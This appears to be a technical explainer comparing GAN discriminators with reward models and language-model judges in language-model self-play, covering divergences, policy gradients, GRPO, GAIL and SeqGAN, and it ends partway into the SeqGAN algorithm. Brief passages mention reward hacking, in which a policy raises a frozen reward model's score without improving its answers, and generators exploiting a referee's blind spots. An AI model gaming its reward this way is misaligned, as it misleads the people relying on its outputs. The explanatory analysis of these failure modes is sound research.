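# GAN discriminators and language GANs as precedent for learned referees in language-model self-play

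## Learned referees: discriminators, reward models and language-model judges

A learned referee is a trained model whose scores or verdicts on another model's outputs are used to train that other model. The idea became famous with the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, produces imitations of real data, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitations from the real data. The generator trains on the discriminator's scores while the discriminator trains on the generator's latest outputs.

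Developers now routinely train large language models on scores from other networks. To make a chatbot more helpful, they can train a reward model on human preferences to score its answers, or have a language model, sometimes the chatbot itself, grade them. Comparing these newer referees with GAN discriminators requires some probability theory.

### Language models and likelihood

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its $m$ tokens:

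$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for all the tokens before the $j$-th. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and repeats.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to give real text high probability, by minimizing the average of $-\log \pi(x_j\mid x_{<j})$ over a large set of documents. The model generates no text during training. Each position in a real document is a prediction problem with a known answer, so every token supplies some signal.

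Perplexity, the usual yardstick for the result, is the exponential of that same average:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\pi(x_j\mid x_{<j})\Big)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 4.3, which means its average uncertainty is the same as in an even choice among 4.3 tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to existing text, so it can be computed without looking at anything the model generates.

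Sampling temperature changes how a program picks tokens from a language model's output without changing the model. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a temperature of zero a common trick for language-model judges because it makes their ratings vary less.

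### Two directions of KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x}P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of real text and $Q$ the model's distribution. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the value of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, although people often call it a distance. The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$, averages over real text, while the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$, averages over the model's own outputs.

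Two examples, each with two possible answers, show the difference. Suppose a prompt asks for the result of a coin toss, and people answer "heads" and "tails" equally often, but the model answers "heads" 99% of the time. Now suppose another prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and people answer "Canberra" 99% of the time and "Sydney" 1%, but the model gives each answer half the time.

| Case | Real text | Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
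|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Capital city | 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the coin case, the model has nearly dropped half of what people write, and the forward divergence penalizes this heavily. As the model's probability of "tails" shrinks to zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, whereas the reverse divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. The capital-city model has the opposite fault. It covers everything people write but also produces a lot of rubbish, which the reverse divergence penalizes more heavily than the forward divergence does.

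A model that minimizes forward KL tends to cover all the modes (clusters of likely outputs) of its target, while one that minimizes reverse KL tends to concentrate on a few. Maximum-likelihood training also tends to cover all the modes, because it is equivalent to minimizing forward KL. Forward KL equals the maximum-likelihood loss minus the entropy of the real text, and that entropy does not depend on the model.

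The two directions favor different solutions only when the model cannot match its target exactly; if it can, both reach zero at the same place. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a toy case with no exact match, in which a single bell curve had to learn a distribution with several humps over the numbers 0 to 9. The bell curve spread itself over all ten numbers when trained by likelihood, but settled on the humps within its reach when trained against a discriminator. Chi and colleagues consider this an advantage of the discriminator because they want a small model that does some things as well as a large one, though it would be a drawback for someone who needed the missing humps.

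### Training on a score

A score gives a model much less information than a real document does, because it usually arrives after the whole output is finished and does not show which token should have come next. Sampled tokens are also discrete, so a tiny change in the model's parameters does not produce a tiny change in the token, and ordinary differentiation through the token cannot show how to change the parameters to improve the score.

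The policy gradient gets around this. The quantity to maximize is the expected score, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $R$ for the score. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Substituting that in gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

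The method samples an output, finds the direction in parameter space that makes that output more likely, and moves the parameters along it in proportion to the score. The formula contains no derivative of $R$, so the method is the same whether the score comes from a person, a computer program or another neural network. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy.

The formula's updates are noisy. Suppose "heads" scores 5 and "tails" scores 4. Each time the model samples "tails", the formula makes "tails" more likely, though the push is slightly weaker than it would be for "heads". The updates are correct on average, but learning is slow. Subtracting a baseline of 4.5 changes the scores to +0.5 for "heads" and −0.5 for "tails", so each sample pushes in the correct direction. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected gradient unchanged,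 because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own outputs.

Where should the baseline come from? For some years the standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained an extra network to predict the score, typically about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, replaced that network with plain arithmetic under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question $G$ times, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to its group:

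$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The answer that scored 1 gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. Every token in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage, and clipping limits the size of each update. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, and the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

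Because of the division, only relative scores matter. Scores of 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so small differences in a referee's scores can produce updates as large as big differences do. If all the scores in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that group. Lambert points out that the division also gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Some researchers therefore leave it out.

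Most methods add a KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage of training. The objective becomes the expected score minus $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and its exact solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

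If the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one scores 1 and the other 0, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99.995% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. A small edge in score can therefore nearly eliminate the other answer unless $\beta$ is large enough. Coefficients used in practice tend to be small. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Chi and colleagues used 0.001. Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

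Training on a score with this penalty amounts to minimizing a reverse KL divergence, with $\pi^{*}$ as the target. The evidence is mixed on whether such training makes models narrow and forgetful, as the coin example suggests it would. Lambert describes an experiment in which models learned to navigate city streets from instructions that used compass directions, and were then tested on instructions that used left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training on demonstrations, which is maximum likelihood, cut it from 80.8% to 1.3%. Lambert favors the explanation that a pretrained model already has many modes, and that updates based on its own samples can move one of them while leaving the rest alone. Mode-seeking pressure can reduce a model's variety, but how much it does so has to be measured.

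### Three kinds of learned referee

The discussion so far applies whether a fixed rule or a learned model supplies the score. For example, Zeng and colleagues describe a rule-based reward scheme for mathematics that gives 2 for an answer matching the known solution, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 for an answer the program cannot parse. Learned referees are used where nobody can write such a rule. The three kinds discussed here differ mainly in the evidence behind their scores and in when, if ever, that evidence is updated.

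| Referee | Evidence behind its score | When its parameters change |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Real examples set against the player's current outputs | Throughout the player's training |
| Reward model | A stock of past comparisons, usually by people | Before the player's training, then usually frozen |
| Language-model judge | General training, a grading prompt and the output itself | Often never, or along with the player if the two are one model |

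A reward model starts as a language model. Developers replace its next-token output with a layer that produces a single number $r$, then train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 73% if $a$ scores 1 point higher than $b$ and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. The training loss is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$.

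Chi and colleagues trained their discriminator with the same loss. Their player is a small language model learning to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a larger model from OpenAI. In every pair, the "chosen" answer comes from GPT-5-Chat and stands in for real data, while the "rejected" answer comes from the player. The discriminator is a reward model in its architecture and mathematics. It is also a discriminator because it always has target examples to compare against and gets new comparisons with every batch, drawn from the player's current output.

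A frozen reward model learned from comparisons of outputs that existed before the player began to train on it. As the player changes, it can start producing text unlike anything in those comparisons, and the scores may then be poor guides. Raising the score on such text without improving the answer is one form of reward hacking. A discriminator is updated as the player changes, but it measures only how much an output resembles the examples. If the examples contain mistakes, a faithful imitation of those mistakes should score well.

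A language model can judge answers without dedicated training, using only a prompt. A well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench gives the judge a user's question, two answers, and a list of qualities to consider, such as helpfulness and accuracy. It tells the judge not to favor an answer for its length or position, and to return a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt includes no correct answer or example of a good one, so the judge relies on its general training and the text it is given. Lambert notes that such judges have tended to do worse than purpose-built reward models on tests designed for reward models, though some developers now train language models specifically for judging.

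### Self-play with a judge

In self-play, a model learns from games or comparisons against itself, its past versions or its own outputs. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play back to TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon in the 1990s by playing itself. Backgammon needs no learned referee, because the rules determine who won. Language is harder to judge, and according to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most self-play with language models has focused on code and mathematics, where a program can check the result.

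Outside those areas, self-play needs a substitute for the rules. SPIN trains the model to distinguish its own outputs from human demonstrations. Self-Rewarding Language Models has the model grade its own outputs and trains it on the grades. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has a single model both set and solve the tasks, and trains it with a self-assigned reward and a KL penalty.

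For example, a model learning to decline wedding invitations might write four drafts of a note. The same model, given a grading prompt, then scores each draft for warmth and tact. A training program pairs a draft that passed with one that failed and adjusts the model to make the first more likely relative to the second. The process then repeats with the updated model. No one ever supplies a note that a real guest sent or finds out how the couple reacted to it.

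*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) ran this kind of loop on questions that have correct answers. The model sampled four answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9, a self-judge scored them, and those scoring 0.5 or more were accepted. Accepted and rejected answers then formed the training pairs. The experimenters kept the answer key out of every prompt and the training signal, so they could use it afterwards to check whether the answers had actually improved.

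GAN researchers ran into discriminators so accurate that their scores no longer helped the generator improve, generators that collapsed onto a handful of outputs, pairs of networks that cycled without converging, and blind spots that the generator learned to exploit. Those discriminators had real examples to compare against, and they kept learning. The judge of the wedding notes has no such examples and may never be updated. Which of these lessons apply to such a judge?

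## How a discriminator's score trains a generator

A GAN's generator never trains on real examples and learns about the data only through the discriminator's scores. In theory, the score for each output depends only on how common that output is in the real data compared with how often the generator produces it.

### The 2014 game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, described a game between two networks. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise, $z$, into a sample, such as an image of a handwritten digit. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Both networks train on the same quantity, $V$, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

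$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples high probabilities. The second term, the only one the generator affects, is high when the discriminator gives generated samples low probabilities. A discriminator that gives every real sample 0.9 and every generated sample 0.1 achieves $V=-0.21$, while one that always outputs 0.5 achieves $-\log 4$, or −1.39.

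The training program alternates between the two networks. It draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, then adjusts the discriminator slightly to raise $V$. Next it generates a fresh batch and adjusts the generator slightly to lower $V$. To calculate the generator's adjustment, it differentiates the score back through the discriminator to find how a small change to each pixel would change the score, then continues back through the generator to its parameters.

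Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator updates per generator update but used one in their experiments because that took the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion every time would have required too much computation and, on a finite dataset, caused overfitting.

### What an optimal discriminator computes

Suppose the generator stays fixed and produces each output $x$ with probability $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$. Then $V$ is a sum over all possible outputs:

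$$V=\sum_x \big[p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

A discriminator of unlimited capacity can set its score for each $x$ separately, so each term has its own maximum. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}/D=p_{\text{gen}}/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Suppose the real data are photos of cats and dogs in equal numbers. The generator makes flawless photos of both, but 90% of them are cats. The optimal discriminator gives a cat photo $0.5/(0.5+0.9)=0.357$ and a dog photo $0.5/(0.5+0.1)=0.833$. The cats score lower only because the generator makes too many of them, so training on this score pushes it to make fewer. A frozen reward model that scores one photo at a time creates no such pressure, because a photo's score doesn't depend on how many cats the generator makes.

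Substituting $D^*$ back into $V$ shows what the generator is minimizing:

$$V(D^*,G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{gen}})$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ to the midpoint between them. It is zero when the two distributions match and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, when they have no outputs in common. If the discriminator returns to its optimum after every change in the generator, the scores move as follows:

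| Generator's cats / dogs | Score for a cat | Score for a dog | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.357 | 0.833 | 0.102 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.021 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row shows the equilibrium of the game, where the discriminator can do no better than chance and $V$ equals $-\log 4$. Every output gets the same score, so changing the generator would not raise the scores of its outputs.

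The generator reaches this row only if the discriminator keeps training alongside it. If the discriminator were frozen in the first row, a dog would always score 0.833, and the generator would do best by producing only dogs. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator's outputs could lose their variety.

### The score as a density ratio

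Dividing $D^*$ by $1-D^*$ gives the density ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{gen}}$. For the dogs it is $0.833/0.167=5$, because dogs are five times as common in the data as among the generator's photos. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) derives the same relation from Bayes' rule. If half of the samples shown to a classifier are real, the odds that a given sample is real equal its density ratio.

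A typical discriminator computes a logit, which can be any real number, and converts it into a probability with the function $\sigma$. The logit of an optimal discriminator is therefore the logarithm of the density ratio, so the logit is −0.59 for the cats and 1.61 for the dogs.

The pairwise discriminator of Chi and colleagues also encodes the log density ratio, because the odds that a given answer in a pair is the player's depend on the difference between the two answers' log density ratios. At the discriminator's optimum, an answer's score is its log density ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean score of a prompt's group of answers, which removes the constant.

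In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) called ratio estimation the key technique that sets GANs apart from other generative models. On this view, the discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary, because it estimates the ratio and passes it to the generator. Goodfellow added that the estimate can suffer from overfitting and underfitting, as in other supervised learning.

The ratio is hardest to estimate when the two distributions are far apart. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires et al., 2026) describes the density chasm, a problem in which even a weak classifier can separate the training samples while its estimate of the ratio is badly off. For instance, if a generator's early images are pure static, almost any feature separates them from photographs, so a classifier can be highly accurate even if it estimates a ratio of a thousand when the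 true ratio is a billion.

Even if the ratio were known exactly, the average log ratio over a distribution known only through samples would still have to be estimated. Amalanshu and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how narrow a reliable confidence interval for that average can be, and the limit rises with the divergence between the two distributions in the ratio. When a player's score is a log density ratio, the player's average score is an estimate of this kind, so it is least certain early in training, when the player is still far from its target.

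### Why the generator's loss changed

The original loss gives the generator the weakest signal when it has the most to improve. Early in training, the discriminator can confidently reject generated samples, so $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat. Its slope with respect to the discriminator's logit has magnitude $D$, which is only 0.01 for a sample that scores 0.01.

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator maximize $\log D$ instead of minimizing $\log(1-D)$. With this non-saturating loss, the slope has size $1-D$, or 0.99 for the same sample. Both losses favor higher scores and have the same fixed point, but the non-saturating loss gives the generator larger updates when its samples score low. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the generator's loss is no longer the negative of the discriminator's.

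The non-saturating loss began as a practical fix, and researchers later disagreed about how to explain it. *Many Paths to Equilibrium: GANs Do Not Need to Decrease a Divergence at Every Step* (2017) reports that non-saturating GANs succeeded on a problem where the Jensen–Shannon divergence provides no useful gradient. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) argues that the method does approximately minimize a divergence, though a different one from Jensen–Shannon.

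### Other losses, other divergences

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed that the 2014 game is one member of a large family. An $f$-divergence has the form

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the forward KL divergence, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives the reverse. The formula requires both probabilities, but a bound makes it possible to estimate the divergence from samples alone:

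$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)\;\ge\;\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[T(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f^*(T(x))]$$

Here $f^*(t)$ is the largest value of $ut-f(u)$ over all $u$, and $T$ is a network that serves as the discriminator. The bound is exact when $T(x)=f'(P(x)/Q(x))$, so the ideal network for every member of the family is a function of the density ratio. The 2014 objective corresponds to one choice of $f$.

The choice of divergence matters when the generator cannot match the data exactly. Nowozin and colleagues trained a single bell curve to imitate a mixture of bell curves. The best fit under forward KL had a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83, while the best fit under reverse KL had a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 1.63. The trained models had similar means, 1.03 for forward KL and 1.56 for reverse KL. Each model did best on the divergence it was trained on.

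Larger networks follow the theory less closely. Goodfellow once believed that GANs made sharp images because they minimized the Jensen–Shannon divergence. He changed his mind when GANs trained on forward KL, which should favor covering every mode, also made sharp images and still covered only a few modes. He concluded that a defect in the training procedure probably caused the limited coverage, so the choice of divergence is a poor guide to how varied a trained generator's output will be.

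Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, dropped the density ratio and used the Wasserstein, or earth-mover, distance. This treats two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. In their example, the data lie along a vertical line and the generator's outputs along a parallel line at a distance $\theta$. The earth-mover distance is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ until the lines coincide and then drops to zero, so it provides no gradient for moving the generator's line closer to the data.

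The distance also has a form that a network can approximate:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_{\text{gen}})=\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(x)]$$

The function $f$ must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. The network that approximates $f$, which Arjovsky and colleagues called a critic, outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. To limit its slope, they clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, a method they called "clearly terrible". They updated the critic five times for each generator update, and argued that training it closer to its optimum would only make its gradients more reliable.

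Suppose cats and dogs lie at a distance of 1 from each other. The best critic scores dogs exactly one point above cats whether dogs make up 10% or 49% of the generator's photos. The distance between the generated and real distributions falls from 0.4 to 0.01, but an individual score shows only which animal is underrepresented, not by how much. An optimal discriminator's scores move closer together as the generator approaches an even split.

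### From a gradient to a reward

An image generator receives both the discriminator's score and the score's derivative with respect to every pixel. Goodfellow described this as a strange kind of reinforcement learning in which the generator has access to the gradients of its reward, and the reward changes as the discriminator learns. Without the gradients, this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a changing reward.

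Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did this for simulated bodies that learn to move by imitating an expert. Their method, known as GAIL, starts from recordings of the expert's states and actions. As *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains, the policy receives a reward for confusing the discriminator, where a standard GAN would differentiate through it. Each round of training has the same steps:

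1. The current policy acts in the simulator and produces a batch of states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step toward telling this batch from the expert's recordings.
3. The policy takes a policy-gradient step on the discriminator's new scores, with a limit on how far it can move from the previous policy in KL divergence.

Ho and Ermon labeled the learner's behavior 1 and the expert's 0, the reverse of the GAN convention, and treated $\log D$ as a cost. Under the usual labels, this cost becomes a reward of $-\log(1-D)$. With an optimal discriminator, the procedure minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's distribution of states and actions and the expert's.

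"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares GAIL with behavioral cloning on nine control tasks. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's actions, much as maximum-likelihood training teaches a language model to predict text. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data tested, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did well on several other tasks once it had enough demonstrations, and on Reacher it needed fewer than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Its advantage was therefore greatest where demonstrations were scarce and practice was easy to obtain. Text differs from this case in that demonstrations are abundant.

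Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, divide methods of this kind into two stages. The discriminator estimates the density ratio, and a separate formula then turns the ratio into a reward. The cats and dogs show how much that formula can change the numbers:

| Reward | What it corresponds to | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D/(1-D)$ | Forward KL | 0.56 | 5.00 |
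| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | Reverse KL | −0.59 | 1.61 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | 0.44 | 1.79 |
| $\log D$ | Non-saturating loss | −1.03 | −0.18 |

The first row recovers maximum likelihood. With the density ratio as the reward, the policy gradient is

$$\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}\,\nabla\log p_{\text{gen}}(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\nabla\log p_{\text{gen}}(x)$$

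and the right-hand side is the gradient of the log-likelihood of real data. In principle, then, a discriminator can teach everything that maximum likelihood teaches. Goodfellow pointed out the practical drawback: nearly all of the gradient comes from the few samples that look most real, so the updates are very noisy. If the generator almost never makes a dog, the reward for one is enormous, but the generator may go a long time without collecting it.

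For the second row, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that using the log density ratio as a reward minimizes reverse KL, and equates this method with AIRL, an earlier algorithm. *f-IRL* (2020) disputes that the two are the same, because the original AIRL used a specially structured discriminator. The reverse KL result still holds for an ordinary discriminator.

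A reward derived from a divergence can still push the generator in the wrong direction. Chirra and colleagues list a method called FAIRL, which is based on forward KL and uses the reward $-\ell e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the log density ratio. This reward is 0.33 for cats and −8.05 for dogs, so a policy-gradient step would make the generator produce even fewer dogs. This happens because the reward is computed as if the ratio were fixed, but the ratio changes as the generator changes. FAIRL's designers argue that in practice the policy gradually spreads to cover the expert's behavior from the outside in.

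Chirra and colleagues automated the search for a better formula. A large language model wrote candidate reward functions as code, combining earlier ones. They trained a policy from scratch with each candidate and kept the functions whose policies ended up closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance. The search used only one simple video game, but the winning function outperformed the hand-designed ones overall on tasks that weren't part of the search.

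GRPO would remove some of these differences because it standardizes the scores within each group. In a group of nine cats and one dog, the dog gets an advantage of +3 and each cat gets −0.33 under every row of the table. With more than two kinds of output, the choice of formula affects the advantages again. Near equilibrium, the true scores are almost equal, so most of the differences that GRPO scales up are estimation errors.

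### The link to actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a second network (the critic) that predicts how much reward the actor's choices will earn. The extra network in PPO is a critic. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes an environment in which a GAN is a special case of actor-critic methods.

In this environment, the actor generates an image without observing anything. The environment then randomly displays either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one. The critic receives the displayed image and predicts the reward, which is the discriminator's task. A few adjustments make this setup match a GAN. For example, the critic trains on the discriminator's loss instead of a squared error, and the actor does not update on rounds that display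 a real image.

The actor's output cannot change its reward, because chance alone decides whether a real or generated image appears. The expected reward is therefore always 0.5, and the true policy gradient is zero. The actor still learns because its updates follow the critic's predictions instead of the reward. Suppose the critic has learned that sharp edges go with a reward of 1. The actor adds sharp edges, but the reward does not rise, so the critic stops predicting a higher reward for them and has to learn another difference between real and generated images. Pfau and Vinyals attribute the adversarial character of GANs to this arrangement, since the two networks have complementary aims in most actor-critic problems.

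A chatbot's reward model is closer to the ordinary critic. It predicts a person's preference, which the chatbot's answer influences, so a higher score can reflect a lasting improvement. A discriminator's high scores are temporary by design, so freezing it breaks the game. Freezing a reward model may be reasonable as long as its predictions still hold for the chatbot's new answers.

Pfau and Vinyals also observed that a fully observable reinforcement learning problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a GAN's generator is supposed to reproduce a whole distribution. If a player only maximizes a fixed score, giving the highest-scoring answer every time is optimal, so any variety has to come from something else, such as a KL penalty.

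### What the convergence proof assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to that of the data, but only under strong assumptions. Both networks must have enough capacity, the discriminator must reach its optimum after every generator update, and each update must improve the generator's distribution directly, by a sufficiently small amount. Under those conditions, the generator descends a convex function of its probabilities, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

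In practice, GAN training does not meet these conditions. It updates the generator network's parameters, and the function need not be convex in those parameters. One discriminator update per round also does not guarantee that the discriminator reaches its optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this gap between theory and practice, and pointed out that neural networks perform well in practice.

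Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that no discriminator with $p$ parameters can distinguish the real distribution, beyond a small margin $\varepsilon$, from one that contains only about $p/\varepsilon^2$ different outputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a discriminator with a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, that is roughly 100 million outputs.

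The proof uses a generator that produces only the items in a large sample of the real data. For any one discriminator, the average score over a large enough sample is close to the average over all real data. A network with $p$ parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, so a sample of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ items is large enough for all of them at once. Giving the discriminator more real data does not help, because the limit is its capacity.

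A score of 0.5 everywhere is therefore weaker evidence of success than the 2014 theory implies. Arora and colleagues showed that, for data that follow a high-dimensional bell curve, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the full distribution and any finite sample from it is $\log 2$, the maximum. A generator could be at this maximum divergence from the data and every discriminator of a given size could still score its output near 0.5.

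The theorem establishes that such generators exist, but training may not find one. A hundred million different photographs would also look varied to anyone browsing them. The bound grows with the size of the discriminator. By the same rough arithmetic, a discriminator with 7 billion parameters would require about 700 billion outputs. A referee the size of a modern language model could therefore require a lot of variety in principle, but whether it does depends on what it has been trained to detect.

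Arora and colleagues also asked whether the game has an equilibrium when both networks are finite. Like rock-paper-scissors, it may have none in which each side sticks to a single strategy. They proved that a large enough mixture of generators can reach an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator can only guess. In their experiments on a standard set of small images, a mixture of five generators and five discriminators raised the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with about five times the parameters reached 7.34.

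Giving the discriminator more capacity may not close the gap completely. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the case of unlimited data and discriminators of any polynomial size, with a limit on how steeply their scores can change. They borrowed an assumption from cryptography, that certain simple functions can stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If such functions exist, there are also fairly small generators whose output distribution is far from the real one in Wasserstein distance, but which none of these discriminators can tell apart from it.

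## Applying adversarial training to text

An image generator can learn from a discriminator's gradient because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. If a pixel gets one percent brighter, the discriminator's score changes slightly, and the derivative shows whether it rises or falls. Words are discrete, and as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SeqGAN*, a slight change to a token usually doesn't correspond to any other token in the vocabulary.

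Between 2016 and 2019, researchers tried several ways around this. Most of their systems were small recurrent networks that wrote short texts such as image captions, lines of news and Chinese quatrains. The researchers usually wanted to reduce exposure bias, the mismatch between training on real prefixes and generating from the model's own earlier tokens. Most of the papers reported better results than maximum likelihood training, but later evaluations did not support this.

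### Where the gradient stops

A text generator samples each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. If a training step raises the probability of "milk" from 0.70 to 0.701, the same random draw almost always gives the same vector, so the vector's derivative is zero. Nie, Narodytska and Patel (2019) explained in *RelGAN* that the chain rule multiplies the discriminator's gradient by that zero, so no gradient reaches the generator's parameters.

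Another option is to skip sampling and give the discriminator the generator's probabilities directly. However, real sentences are encoded as ones and zeros, while the generator's would contain entries like 0.7 and 0.2, so a discriminator could tell them apart by looking for fractions and learn nothing about language. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) acknowledges that the approach might seem hopeless for this reason. Several groups used it anyway, and picked the most likely token at each position when they wanted actual text.

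The other option is to train the generator without the discriminator's gradient. In talk slides, Goodfellow (2016) listed differentiability as a requirement for a GAN's generator, but added that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, could in theory handle discrete variables. The drawback is that the generator then gets only one number for a whole sentence.

### SeqGAN

SeqGAN puts the policy gradient to work on text, much as Ho and Ermon did for simulated bodies in the same year. Its generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes one token at a time, and its discriminator is a convolutional network that scores complete sentences. The algorithm runs as follows:

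1. Train the generator on real sentences by maximum likelihood.
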